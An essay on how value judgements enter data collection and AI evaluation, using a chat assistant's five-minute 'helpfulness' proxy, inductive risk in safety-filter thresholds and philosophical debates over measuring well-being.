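# Value judgements in what datasets measure, and what follows for proxy objectives

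## From a concept to a recorded number

Whoever creates a dataset decides which features of the world to record and in what form, and whatever they leave out is missing from every later analysis. The makers of tests for artificial intelligence systems likewise choose which abilities to cover. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether such choices rest on judgements about what matters and, if they do, whether the resulting findings are any less objective. The dispute has practical importance in machine learning because engineers also train systems to score well on what someone recorded.

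Suppose a firm uses a language model as a chat assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and bills. The managers want to know whether the assistant is helpful. The chat software already stores when each chat opens and closes, so an analyst writes a rule that a chat counts as helpful if the customer closes it within five minutes. In March, customers closed 73% of chats within five minutes, and the analyst reports that the assistant is helpful 73% of the time.

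The analyst answered a different question from the one the managers asked. Measurement theory, which social scientists developed for measuring things like ideology and democracy, has names for the points between question and answer where this can happen.

### Four levels

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, distinguishes four levels in any measurement of an abstract concept. It adapts a scheme that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for political science.

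The managers begin with the background concept, which is everything that people might mean by "helpful". A customer may mean that the assistant fixed the problem, that it was quick, or that it was candid about what it could not do. The finance director may mean that fewer people ring the call centre. These meanings can conflict even in ordinary cases. An assistant that tells a customer about a refund she did not know the firm owed her has helped her and cost the firm money. The term "hate speech" also has several meanings. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a practical reading, speech that promotes violence, with a normative one, speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing.

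To measure this, the managers have to choose a systematised concept, which is an explicit definition that narrows the background concept and explains how it connects to things one can observe. The firm might write that the assistant is helpful to the extent that customers who bring a problem leave with it solved and do not contact the firm about it again within a week. The definition comes with indicators, which are variables that capture the relevant facts (whether the assistant solved the problem, whether the customer came back), and a statement of how to combine them. Wallach and colleagues think this stage, before anyone has written software, is the right time to involve other people. A consumer group or a call-centre worker can read a definition and object to it, but few of them can read the code.

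The next step is the measurement instrument, which is the set of procedures and tools that produce the values, such as a classifier, guidelines for human annotators, a scoring rule or a formula for averaging. For the firm's definition, the instrument might be a panel of reviewers who read transcripts, plus a search of the call-centre log. Details of the instrument can do harm by themselves. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result.

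The measurements are the final outputs, here a yes or no for each chat and 73% for March. People should then check whether the instrument and its results can be trusted, a process Wallach and colleagues call interrogation.

The scheme is useful mainly because it separates disagreements about the definition from disagreements about the instrument. Its worked example is a measurement of how far a system's outputs demean social groups. The researchers select some groups, draw on research about language to list patterns that mark demeaning text (such as equating a group with an animal or a disease), count the patterns and add up the counts. Someone might object that the list omits the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational". This objection concerns the definition, so debugging can't resolve it. If a bug drops one of the counts from the total, however, the instrument needs fixing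 and the definition doesn't have to change.

### The jump from word to instrument

According to Wallach and colleagues, people in machine learning often appear to jump from the background concept to the measurement instrument, with no explicit definition in between. The firm's analyst did this when he measured helpfulness by how long a chat lasted. His rule implies that a helpful chat is a short one, but no manager ever agreed to that definition, because nobody wrote it down.

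Their evidence is a handful of cases. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, define a stereotype only in general terms, so crowdworkers must decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as one. Similarly, researchers who study whether a model reproduces its training data must decide whether a copied passage has to be 30 tokens (the word fragments that models process) or 50 tokens long to count, and whether a translation is nearly verbatim. Each decision changes what the resulting number means, and the number matters in disputes about privacy and copyright.

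*Position* argues its case from examples and earlier critiques. Systematic reviews of benchmarks would be needed to show how common the jump is. *Position* also concedes that the descriptions of most mathematics tests show some light systematisation, for example when they make clear whether a score reflects the final answer or the steps of reasoning. In those cases there is a definition, but it is incomplete.

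### Proxies and validity

The *target concept* is what someone wants a measurement to capture, here helpfulness. An *operationalisation* is the rule that turns the target concept into something a person or machine can record. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the measurement captures its target concept. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is a matter of degree and has to be argued for with several kinds of evidence. The firm could gather some evidence with little effort by checking whether customers who close their chats quickly phone the call centre afterwards more often than other customers do.

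In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that a measure's validity depends on the claim someone wants to support with it, and not on the measure alone. For example, a system's success on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is decent evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, the five-minute rule may be a fine basis for claims about how long customers stay in the chat, which the firm needs to know when it buys server capacity, but it is harder to justify as a basis for claims about whether the chat was helpful. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that some measurement theorists do not share their view of validity, though several professional bodies in educational and psychological testing endorse it.

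A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that someone uses in place of the target concept. The standard example in Jacobs and Wallach is income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. In the simplest case, using this proxy means assuming that status equals income, $s = i$, and that recorded income equals true income, $\hat{\imath} = i$. Together, these assumptions give $s = \hat{\imath}$. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. For example, an artist with a large inheritance and few sales has a higher status than their low income suggests, even when that income is recorded correctly. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes an employer who uses a candidate's average salary over the last three years as a proxy for the candidate's quality. Even if the salary figures were perfect, the proxy would carry existing pay gaps between men and women, and between racial groups,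 into the employer's judgement of who is a good candidate.

### Three faults that look alike

When a number is misleading, people tend to say the data are bad. This can mean at least three things, each of which needs a different fix.

*A noisy record of the right thing.* Suppose the firm adopts the definition about solved problems and pays reviewers to score each chat from 0 to 10. Reviewers get tired and misread things, so any single score is a little off. Jacobs and Wallach write the general case, with a person's height as the example, as

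$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $h$ is the true height, $\hat{h}_n$ is the $n$-th measurement and $\epsilon_n$ is its error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements closes in on the truth. With independent errors whose standard deviation is 2 points, the mean of 100 reviews of the same chat has a standard error of only 0.2. So the cure for noise is more measurement, provided the errors really do centre on zero. On dating websites they don't. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study in which men and women both overstated their height, men more often and by more, and an average over a million such profiles would be very precise and still too tall.

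*Biased sampling.* Suppose every score is perfect, but the firm reviews only chats from its website and none from its phone app. Say the assistant solves 80% of billing questions and 40% of technical faults, and customers bring the two equally often, so the true success rate is 60%. If nine in ten website chats concern billing, the reviewers will find a success rate of 76%. Reviewing more website chats will only make them more confident in that figure. The firm has to review app chats too, or reweight its figures if it knows the true mix of billing questions and technical faults. Sen, Flöck and colleagues (2019) class such faults as errors of representation, separate from errors of measurement, in *TED-On*, a framework for errors in studies of online behaviour. Wallach and colleagues likewise treat the choice of which outputs to examine as separate from their four levels.

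The five-minute rule accurately records something other than the concept it is meant to measure. The clock is right to the second and the software logs every chat, so the data have neither noise nor a biased sample. Five of the chats follow.

| What happened | Closed within five minutes | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for opening hours and gets them in one minute | Yes | Yes |
| Customer disputes a charge, gives up after three minutes and telephones | Yes | No |
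| Customer gets a complicated refund after twelve minutes | No | Yes |
| Customer gets a wrong answer, believes it and leaves after two minutes | Yes | No |
| Customer gets nowhere and leaves after fifteen minutes | No | No |

The rule credits the assistant with three successes, but the assistant solved only two problems, and the two columns agree on only two of the five chats. This disagreement comes from the rule rather than from noise, so collecting another million chats would give 73% again, only more precisely. The rule is very *reliable*, in the technical sense that similar inputs give similar outputs, but it has poor construct validity. The firm can fix that only by recording something different or by claiming less.

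Sen and colleagues explain why behavioural logs are prone to this fault. People who answer a survey know they are being studied, and they may misremember or give the answer that makes them look good. Logs avoid these problems because they record what people did, usually when those people were unaware of any study. But nobody asked them a question either, so the researcher has to infer what their behaviour meant. For example, a user might close a chat window because they got the help they needed or because they gave up.

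### Value judgements

Whether the clock records "something else" depends on what the firm valued. If a manager only ever wanted short chats, the clock records the right thing.

A *value judgement* is a judgement that something is good, bad, important or worth pursuing, rather than a judgement about what is the case. In a 1917 essay that appears in English in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, the sociologist Max Weber defined value judgements more narrowly as practical evaluations of things within our influence as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The claim that customers closed 73% of chats within five minutes is factual, but the claim that a customer's time matters more than a thorough answer is a value judgement, which can't be settled from the chat log.

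Philosophers further divide values into epistemic and non-epistemic. *Epistemic values* concern getting at the truth. *Scientific Objectivity*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists predictive accuracy, scope, explanatory power, simplicity and coherence with accepted theories among them. These values can conflict, as when a researcher must choose between a simple curve that fits the data roughly and a complicated one that fits closely, but most philosophers regard such judgements as harmless to objectivity. *Non-epistemic values*, which the entry calls contextual, are moral, political, prudential or aesthetic. Its examples include justice, pleasure and the conservation of nature. The analyst appeals to an epistemic value if he prefers the clock to the reviewers because it makes fewer errors, and to a prudential one if he prefers it because reviewers cost money.

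The philosopher Helen Longino disputes the division. She argues that even simplicity and consistency can bring political assumptions into science, and proposes alternatives such as novelty and applicability to human needs. If she is right, justifying a choice by its simplicity does not by itself show that the choice was free of politics.

According to *Scientific Objectivity*, almost everyone in the debate accepts that interests and values often influence which problem a scientist takes up. They disagree about the later stages, when scientists gather evidence and decide which hypotheses to accept. Choosing what to record belongs to both the early and later stages. When the analyst chose to record how long chats lasted, he chose a question (are the chats short?) and also decided what would count as evidence on the managers' question (is the assistant helpful?).

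### When the record becomes a goal

So far the firm has only looked at its number. Suppose the managers now retrain the assistant to raise the share of chats that close within five minutes, or test two versions and keep whichever scores higher. The proxy has become a *proxy objective*, a proxy that people train, select or reward a system to increase. Before, a poor proxy only gave the managers a wrong belief about the assistant, but now it also affects how the assistant behaves. Curt replies would raise the score, and so would anything that made customers give up sooner. Salaudeen and colleagues compare further training on an ill-chosen measure to "teaching to the test" in schools. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people aim at it.

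The same thing can happen to a whole research field through a benchmark. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric, which people take to stand for certain tasks or abilities and which researchers in a field have adopted as their common way of comparing methods. The metric reduces performance to a single number. The firm's five-minute rule is not a benchmark by this definition, however many chats it covers, because only one firm uses it. If the firm published a thousand customer questions with a scoring rule, and rival developers began to rank their assistants by the result, the questions and rule together would be a benchmark. The developers, most of whom would never have met the analyst, would then be competing on his idea of helpfulness.

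Do choices about what to record rest on non-epistemic values, or can someone make them on epistemic grounds alone? And when the record becomes a goal, what happens to the things people care about that nobody recorded?

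## Where value judgements enter a measurement

The analyst made several choices to reach his 73%, and any of them could have involved a value judgement. Whoever builds a dataset or a test has to choose what to study, define the concept, and decide which errors are worse. If the score has several parts, they also have to choose the parts and their weights. People tend to lump these choices together when they call data "value-laden", but the same person can make one on purely epistemic grounds and another on moral ones.

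### Choosing what to study

Max Weber gave the classic argument that researchers' values determine what they study. Any event, even a single sale in a market, has endless features and causes, so nobody can describe all of it, and a researcher has to treat some finite part as worth knowing. Some of Weber's contemporaries thought that scientific laws could settle which part, since the important features would be those that recur and fall under a law. Weber replied that a law covers what many events have in common, whereas social scientists often want to understand something particular, such as how exchange for money came to dominate modern economies. Someone could know every law of exchange and still not know why that development deserves attention. Weber thought it deserves attention because of its connection with things we value.

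In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova describes two later forms of this view. Hugh Lacey calls basic research autonomous when its priorities are free of outside moral, cultural or economic influence, and he regards this autonomy as an impossible ideal. Scientists have to start with a strategy, a view about what there is to know and how to find it out, and they always form it in a particular time and culture. Lacey adds that a lack of autonomy need not undermine the authority of science. Philip Kitcher recommends that moral and political values endorsed by a representative community set the scientific agenda, and he calls a science that works this way well-ordered.

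A city with money for one survey might measure either lead in its tap water or nitrogen dioxide beside its roads. The choice may reflect whose health the council worries about, but the concentration of lead in a given tap's water doesn't depend on why the council chose to measure it.

Funders of AI research make such choices too. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount how DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded to decades of overblown promises about artificial intelligence. In the late 1980s it began to organise research around concrete learning problems, with public data for building models and unseen data for scoring them. Whoever specified the problem decided what the competing teams would try to make a machine do. An AI company makes a similar choice today when it pays to test whether its model can assist a cyberattack but does not test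 whether the model flatters its users.

### Defining the concept

Some concepts contain an evaluation. Philosophers call *good*, *bad*, *right* and *ought* thin concepts, because a person who applies one of them evaluates a thing without describing it much. A *thick concept* both describes and evaluates. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives selfishness as an example. To call an act selfish is to criticise it and to say that the person put herself ahead of others to a significant degree. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term in 1985, held that our use of thick concepts is guided by the way the world is, and that they often give people a reason to act when they apply. Health, cruelty and helpfulness are also thick concepts.

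Philosophers disagree about how closely the description and the evaluation in such words are connected. Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, so a plain description commits the speaker to an evaluation. A common reply applies the same argument to the word "lewd". Someone can accept that a dance is an overt sexual display but refuse to condemn it, because he rejects the sexual morality that the word usually conveys.

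If the reply is right, the makers of an image filter can record overt sexual displays without agreeing that anything is wrong with them. They make a further judgement when they name the column "inappropriate".

Alexandrova's interest is in what happens when a concept of this kind turns up in a scientific finding. She calls a hypothesis *mixed* if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
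2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement about what that variable is.

One of Alexandrova's examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. The length of a commute is an ordinary empirical variable, and researchers can check the association with data. But they also need to define well-being, which means taking a view about what is good for a person. According to Alexandrova, psychologists choose between three definitions.

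Take a nurse who moves to a bigger house in the country and now drives for ninety minutes to work and ninety minutes back.

| Conception of well-being | What a researcher records | What the nurse might report after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness, a favourable balance of positive over negative emotions | Her feelings at sampled moments of the day | More irritation and tiredness than before |
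| Life satisfaction | Her judgement of how her life is going overall | Higher than before, because she loves the house |
| Flourishing, a set of strengths such as competence, relatedness, achievement and meaning | Her reports about each of these aspects of her life | Much the same at work, but less contact with friends |

The move made the nurse worse off on the first record and better off on the second. On the third, whether it made her better off depends on how much weight her friendships get relative to everything else. More data about her would make each record more exact, but it wouldn't show which one measures her well-being.

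A researcher can make a mixed claim without thinking about the value judgement behind it. Alexandrova distinguishes a researcher who adopts a measure because she believes it best captures well-being from one who follows her field's standard procedure. The second researcher also relies on a value judgement, but the founders of the field made it for her.

A common rule for assessing hiring software inherits a value judgement. Under this rule, a tool has a disparate impact if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, point out that this cut-off comes from legal precedent and tradition, and that no empirical evidence shows it to represent unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. Suppose a tool selects 50% of male applicants and 37% of female applicants. The ratio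 is 0.74, so the tool is unfair under the 80% rule but fair under a 70% rule. "This tool treats women unfairly" is therefore a mixed claim, and its truth can depend on a cut-off that most people who use it did not choose.

Wilson and colleagues treat the doubt about the cut-off as a lack of knowledge that research can reduce. I expect research to reduce only part of that doubt.

For instance, it could show how often a ratio of 0.74 arises by chance, but how large a gap an employer may fairly tolerate is also a moral question.

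Some definitions change a result without any moral or political judgement. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) notes that developers who want a system to use few resources can measure this in at least three ways: by elapsed time, arithmetic operations or passes through the training data. System A might be more economical than system B on one measure and less economical on another. Ratti counts economy as a cognitive (that is, epistemic) value, and on that view the comparison isn't a mixed claim. But a firm that wants economy to reduce its electricity bill has a prudential reason, so the classification depends partly on why someone wants the measure.

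### Deciding which errors matter more

Even when everyone agrees on a definition, someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to apply it. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Richard Rudner had already based an argument on this risk in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He wanted to find value judgements within scientific procedure itself. He thought the argument that values guide the choice of topic was too weak, because an opponent can reply that scientists choose their problems before the science begins.

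He argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that is an ethical matter. A scientist should want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

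Rudner wrote about the final step, when a scientist accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that the same risk arises earlier, when researchers choose a method and when they classify their data. Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, published in 1978 by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They fed dioxin to rats for two years and looked for tumours in slides of the livers. Another pathologist reread the slides of the female rats in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a team of seven reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings produced different tumour counts from the same slides. The 1990 team could not agree and settled cases by majority vote.

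In a study of whether dioxin causes cancer, some growths are borderline, so a pathologist has to lean towards calling them harmless or malignant. Calling them all harmless will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer and may lead to weak regulation, while a pathologist who calls them all malignant will count some harmless growths as cancers, and industry may then pay for unnecessary rules.

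Researchers face a similar trade-off when they choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how much more cancer the dosed rats must have than the undosed ones before the difference counts as an effect of dioxin. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Here, using more animals would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats.

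For Douglas, values may affect how much evidence to demand before calling a growth malignant, but they are not evidence that it is malignant. She calls this an *indirect* role. Values play a *direct* role when they are themselves the reason to accept a claim. Inductive risk justifies only the indirect role. Douglas developed this distinction further in a 2009 book.

The makers of an AI safety filter face the pathologist's problem when they decide how suspicious an answer must be before the filter labels it "unsafe". A false alarm blocks a harmless answer, and a miss lets a harmful one through. Decision theory has a simple rule for such cases, which Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use to test whether language models act consistently with their own beliefs. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is unsafe, $c_{\text{FP}}$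 the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{FN}}$ the cost of a miss. Blocking the answer has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}}$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{FN}}$. The two are equal at

$$p^{\star} = \frac{c_{\text{FP}}}{c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}}}$$

and the filter should block any answer whose probability is at or above $p^{\star}$. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If they are equally bad it is 0.5, and if a false alarm is ten times as bad it is 10/11, or about 0.91.

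In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, the filter's probabilities are accurate. It gives 600 answers a 5% probability of being unsafe, 200 answers 20%, 100 answers 40%, 60 answers 70% and 40 answers 95%, so 190 of the answers are unsafe. The last three columns give the weighted total of the errors, with the less serious error counted as 1.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss is ten times as bad | Cost if both are equally bad | Cost if a false alarm is ten times as bad |
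|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 240 | 30 | **540** | 270 | 2,430 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 110 | 1,120 | **130** | 310 |
| 0.91 | 2 | 152 | 1,522 | 154 | **172** |

Each of the three thresholds is best under one view of how bad each kind of error is, and worse under the other two. The lowest might suit a helpline for teenagers, where a missed unsafe answer could encourage self-harm. A historian who needs answers about massacres might reasonably want a higher one. The choice also changes the share of answers labelled unsafe, which is 40% at the lowest threshold, 10% at the middle one and 4% at the highest. A reader who saw only those percentages could think they described three different assistants.

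No threshold is neutral. Even a developer who picks the one with the fewest errors has treated both kinds of error as equally bad. Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with some test cases that don't state how bad one kind of error is. The correct response in those cases is to give a probability and decline to decide, because choosing a threshold requires knowing how bad both kinds are.

Developers sometimes use a metric to set the balance instead. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that really are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe answers that the filter flags. The F-beta score combines the two, and the developer chooses $\beta$ to set how much recall counts. Ratti observes that this choice can depend on how serious each mistake would be. In the example, the middle threshold scores slightly higher than the lowest when $\beta = 1$ (0.55 against 0.54), but the lowest scores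 much higher when $\beta = 2$ (0.69 against 0.47).

One objection is that researchers could report the probability and leave the threshold to whoever has to act. Douglas answers that many of the risky decisions come before there is any probability to report, and the people who act on the report never see them. For instance, the filter learned its probabilities from examples that human annotators had labelled, and an annotator who called every doubtful answer unsafe would have raised all of those probabilities. Rudner's answer was weaker. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, so the problem returns. This is not very convincing, since a person can be 70% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence.

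### Choosing and weighting the components

Many scores add up several components:

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here each $x$ is the score on one component and each $w$ is its weight. A researcher measuring flourishing might ask about competence, relatedness, achievement and meaning, and give each a weight of 0.25. Another might use the same four components but give relatedness half the total weight because she thinks friendship matters more than success. They agree on what flourishing consists of but disagree about how much each part matters.

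The formula has no term for freedom from pain, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. If a woman's arthritis gets worse, her score stays the same unless the pain also affects one of the four components. It is hard to say here whether the researcher has left out a component or defined flourishing more narrowly. A team has more clearly left out a component when its own definition includes freedom from pain but it drops the question to keep the survey short.

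People can leave something out of a measurement without thinking it unimportant. Suppose the firm from the earlier example wants to buy a new assistant and scores each candidate by averaging two tests, one for refusing dangerous requests and one for accuracy. Two assistants both get 90 and 80, for an average of 85. One of them never reveals a customer's address to a stranger, and the other does so in one chat in fifty. If the firm buys whichever assistant scores higher and tosses a coin when they tie, privacy has no effect on the decision. The firm then acts as if it had judged privacy to be worth nothing, even if the managers just forgot about it.

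But suppose the firm's lawyers can veto any assistant that leaks addresses. Privacy still has a weight of zero in the score, yet the lawyers can reject an assistant over it however high the assistant scores. A weight of zero means that the firm considers privacy unimportant only when the score alone decides, so to work out what the firm values, we need to know how it uses the formula as well as the formula itself.

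Weights can also enter a score without anyone writing them down. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the standard definition of a model's error on a benchmark as the average of its errors over all the examples in the evaluation set, so each type of example gets a weight equal to its share of the set. If a test has 900 questions in English and 100 in Swahili, a gain of ten percentage points on the English questions raises the overall score by nine points, and the same gain in Swahili raises it by one. A gain in Yoruba, which isn't on the test, doesn't raise it at all. The nine-to-one split has a good epistemic justification if nine in ten users write in English and the developer wants to predict how often the model will answer a typical question correctly. Someone who thinks the model should serve speakers of each language equally well needs different weights. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that newer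 benchmarks such as SuperGLUE and HELM, which often combine several tasks, datasets and metrics, raise further questions about how to add up the scores.

### Is a definition just another choice of topic?

Alexandrova distinguishes the values in a mixed claim from the values that set a research agenda. She argues that people can have moral and political reasons to start a science of well-being without having to make mixed claims, because they could insist on a value-free definition. She also distinguishes mixed claims from inductive risk, because a claim about well-being would still presuppose a standard of what is good for people even if scientists stopped considering the moral consequences of error.

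Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, replies that Alexandrova's argument about agendas conflates two claims. The first is that all agenda-setting values lead to mixed claims, which Peters agrees is false. The second is that all mixed claims rest on agenda-setting values. Alexandrova would have to refute this second claim to show that mixed claims are special, but Peters finds no argument against it in her paper, and he thinks it is true. For example, psychologists who decide that life satisfaction is the best conception of well-being will study life satisfaction and not happiness. Their value judgement has directed their attention to one phenomenon over another, as agenda-setting values do.

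Peters is right about the logic, and his example shows that a definition sets an agenda, but not that this is all a definition does. Two psychologists who disagree about well-being can both accept the finding that long commutes lower life satisfaction. If the paper instead reports that long commutes lower *well-being*, the psychologist who equates well-being with happiness has a reason to object, although the data are the same. Both wordings depend on a value judgement for their choice of topic, but the second also depends on one for its meaning. Alexandrova can reasonably treat that as a separate role, even if the same judgement plays both.

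## Does a value-laden choice of measure make the results value-laden?

Suppose a psychologist measures life satisfaction rather than happiness because she thinks people's own verdict on their lives matters more than their moods. She has clearly used her values to choose a measure. People who conclude that her findings are value-laden too usually rely on something like this argument:

1. Any dataset records only some of what its makers could have recorded.
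2. Selecting what to record requires a standard of what matters.
3. When people collect data to guide action, that standard includes non-epistemic values.
4. So the selection rests on value judgements.
5. So findings drawn from the data rest on value judgements too.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the later steps are less certain. Ernest Nagel, in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, a section of his 1961 book *The Structure of Science*, called it "well-nigh truistic" that researchers in any field study only selected parts of it. For example, a thermometer that logs the air temperature in a park once an hour doesn't record the humidity, or the temperature between readings.

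### A dataset that seems to take everything

A web crawler is a program that starts from a list of addresses, saves the pages it finds there and follows their links to more pages. Nobody reads the pages and decides which are important, so a crawl looks like a counterexample to premise 2.

A web crawl does leave things out, including pages behind a password and anything people said aloud but never typed. Its operators also set rules, such as a limit of 1,000 pages per site. That limit might remove most of a newspaper's archive and nothing from a small blog, even though the engineer who set it had no view about newspapers and only wanted to stop the disks filling up. Selection can therefore happen by accident, so premise 2 is too strong as it stands.

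The claim becomes more plausible when someone uses the crawl. A linguist who treats it as a record of how people write English assumes that the text it leaves out makes little difference to her question. This is a judgement about what matters, but she can make it on purely epistemic grounds, for instance by comparing the crawl with a collection of private letters.

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) discusses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. ImageNet's creators had to choose the labels, and critics have argued that those choices were deeply value-laden, even though the creators may have thought they were neutrally cataloguing images of the world.

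### Choosing a measure because no one has tried it

Suppose forty studies have looked at commuting and life satisfaction, and none at commuting and people's sense of meaning. A psychologist chooses to measure meaning to fill the gap. Peters uses this kind of case to show that a scientist can choose a measure without judging it to be the most important or plausible one. She only has to value exploring an area thoroughly, which is an epistemic value.

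In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a post about her 2017 book, Alexandrova argues that scientists who say they are merely curious still tell the public what is worth studying when they take on a project, and are responsible for that message. A scientist who reports that happy workers are more productive should expect employers to use the result to screen for miserable people and fire them. Scientists whose research is publicly funded also owe the public a measure they can justify to it.

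This shows that the curious scientist has moral duties, but not that she chose her measure for a moral reason, so Peters's case still holds. It doesn't refute premise 3, though, because that premise covers only data that people collect to guide action. If a transport ministry later cites the study as a reason to shorten commutes, the ministry has judged that a sense of meaning is important, even if the psychologist who chose the measure never did.

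Step 4 follows where premises 2 and 3 both hold, and it is less controversial than it sounds. Nagel accepted for the sake of argument that social scientists study only what bears on their cultural values. An economist who prizes the free market may look for the activities that sustain it, and a physiologist may look for the processes that keep the body's temperature constant. In both cases, the reason for choosing the topic doesn't settle whether the researcher weighed the evidence properly. O'Neill and Uebel (2008) likewise note that the logical empiricists, a school of philosophers who wanted social science to be value-free, let a theorist's values decide which problems to study. They wanted to exclude only unconditional value judgements.

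The dispute is therefore about the move from step 4 to step 5.

### Estimating and appraising

Nagel was replying to people who thought fact and value are inseparable in the study of human behaviour. The political philosopher Leo Strauss had argued that a social scientist can't honestly describe a concentration camp without speaking of cruelty. He thought every reader would see that the acts were cruel, so a report that avoided the word would be a "bitter satire".

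Nagel thought this argument conflated two things that people call value judgements, and he used anaemia to distinguish them. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal and is worse at keeping its temperature constant. The normal number varies with age and altitude, so a physiologist has to judge whether the evidence justifies calling a particular animal anaemic. Nagel called this a characterising judgement, and Alexandrova calls it *estimating*. The physiologist may also judge that anaemia is a bad thing for an animal to have, which is *appraising*. She has to judge that this animal is anaemic before she can deplore its anaemia, but she can make the first judgement without making the second.

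Nagel conceded that people who use the word "cruelty" normally condemn as well as describe. He pointed out that physicists do the same when they call a chronometer inaccurate or a pump inefficient. He also admitted that separating the description from the condemnation is often too unwieldy to be worth doing, but he didn't think this practical difficulty proved the separation impossible.

Alexandrova turns the distinction into a recipe for rewriting mixed claims (claims that relate two variables, at least one of which presupposes a value judgement in its definition). Let $T$ be a thick concept such as well-being, $O$ an operationalisation of it and $C$ a claim about causes or correlations. A scientist who wants only to estimate would write:

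> If we operationalise $T$ as $O$, then $C$.

The claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being becomes "if we operationalise well-being as life satisfaction, then long commutes are associated with lower well-being". This is in effect only the claim that people with long commutes report lower life satisfaction, which doesn't use the disputed word "well-being".

So 5 does not follow from 4. The psychologist's values explain why she has this finding rather than one about happiness, but people can accept the finding without sharing those values.

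It is less clear whether Nagel wanted scientists to write this way. Alexandrova reads him as trying to remove appraisal from science. Peters answers that Nagel claimed only that an ethically neutral social science is possible. Holroyd, in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, prefers Alexandrova's reading, because Nagel later described objective science as "value-free and unbiased".

### Someone still has to fill in the "if"

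Alexandrova objects that the conditional form moves the value judgement to an earlier stage, where it is even less appropriate. A scientist can't write the conditional until she has decided what to put after "if". Alexandrova considers three ways Nagel's followers could make that decision without appraising anything, and Peters defends all three.

A scientist might use whatever the people she studies mean by well-being. Alexandrova replies that people disagree even within one community, and that any rule for settling their disagreement is itself normative. Peters suggests either taking the majority's view or reporting how many people hold each view alongside the finding. The second option is better because taking the majority's view requires a reason for overriding the minority. A report such as "60% of residents define well-being as life satisfaction, and by that definition long commutes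 lower it" doesn't take sides, although the scientist still has to decide whom to ask.

She could also study every definition and publish a conditional for each. Psychologists mostly use three, but Alexandrova sees no reason to stop there, since philosophers and religious thinkers have also identified well-being with knowledge of God and with a meditative state. Nobody can test them all, so someone has to judge which are plausible enough to shortlist. Peters applies his case of the untried measure here. He adds that even a scientist who picks the definition she finds most important is within Nagel's rules, which allow values to guide the choice of what to study. This seems right as a defence of the findings, but the shortlist as a whole can still be lopsided. Readers who see forty conditionals about life satisfaction and none about friendship may conclude that life satisfaction matters more.

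The remaining proposal is that philosophers or elected politicians choose the definition and scientists do the rest. Alexandrova's first objection is that value judgements are still needed after the definition is chosen. Researchers who define well-being as authentic happiness need an account of authenticity, economists who define it by people's preferences have to say which preferences are "clean" enough to count, and researchers who study children have to distinguish healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. She doesn't rest her case on this objection, because a philosopher could join the laboratory and rule on each question as it came up. Her main objection is that the arrangement wastes what scientists know about values. Developmental psychologists, for example, believe that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

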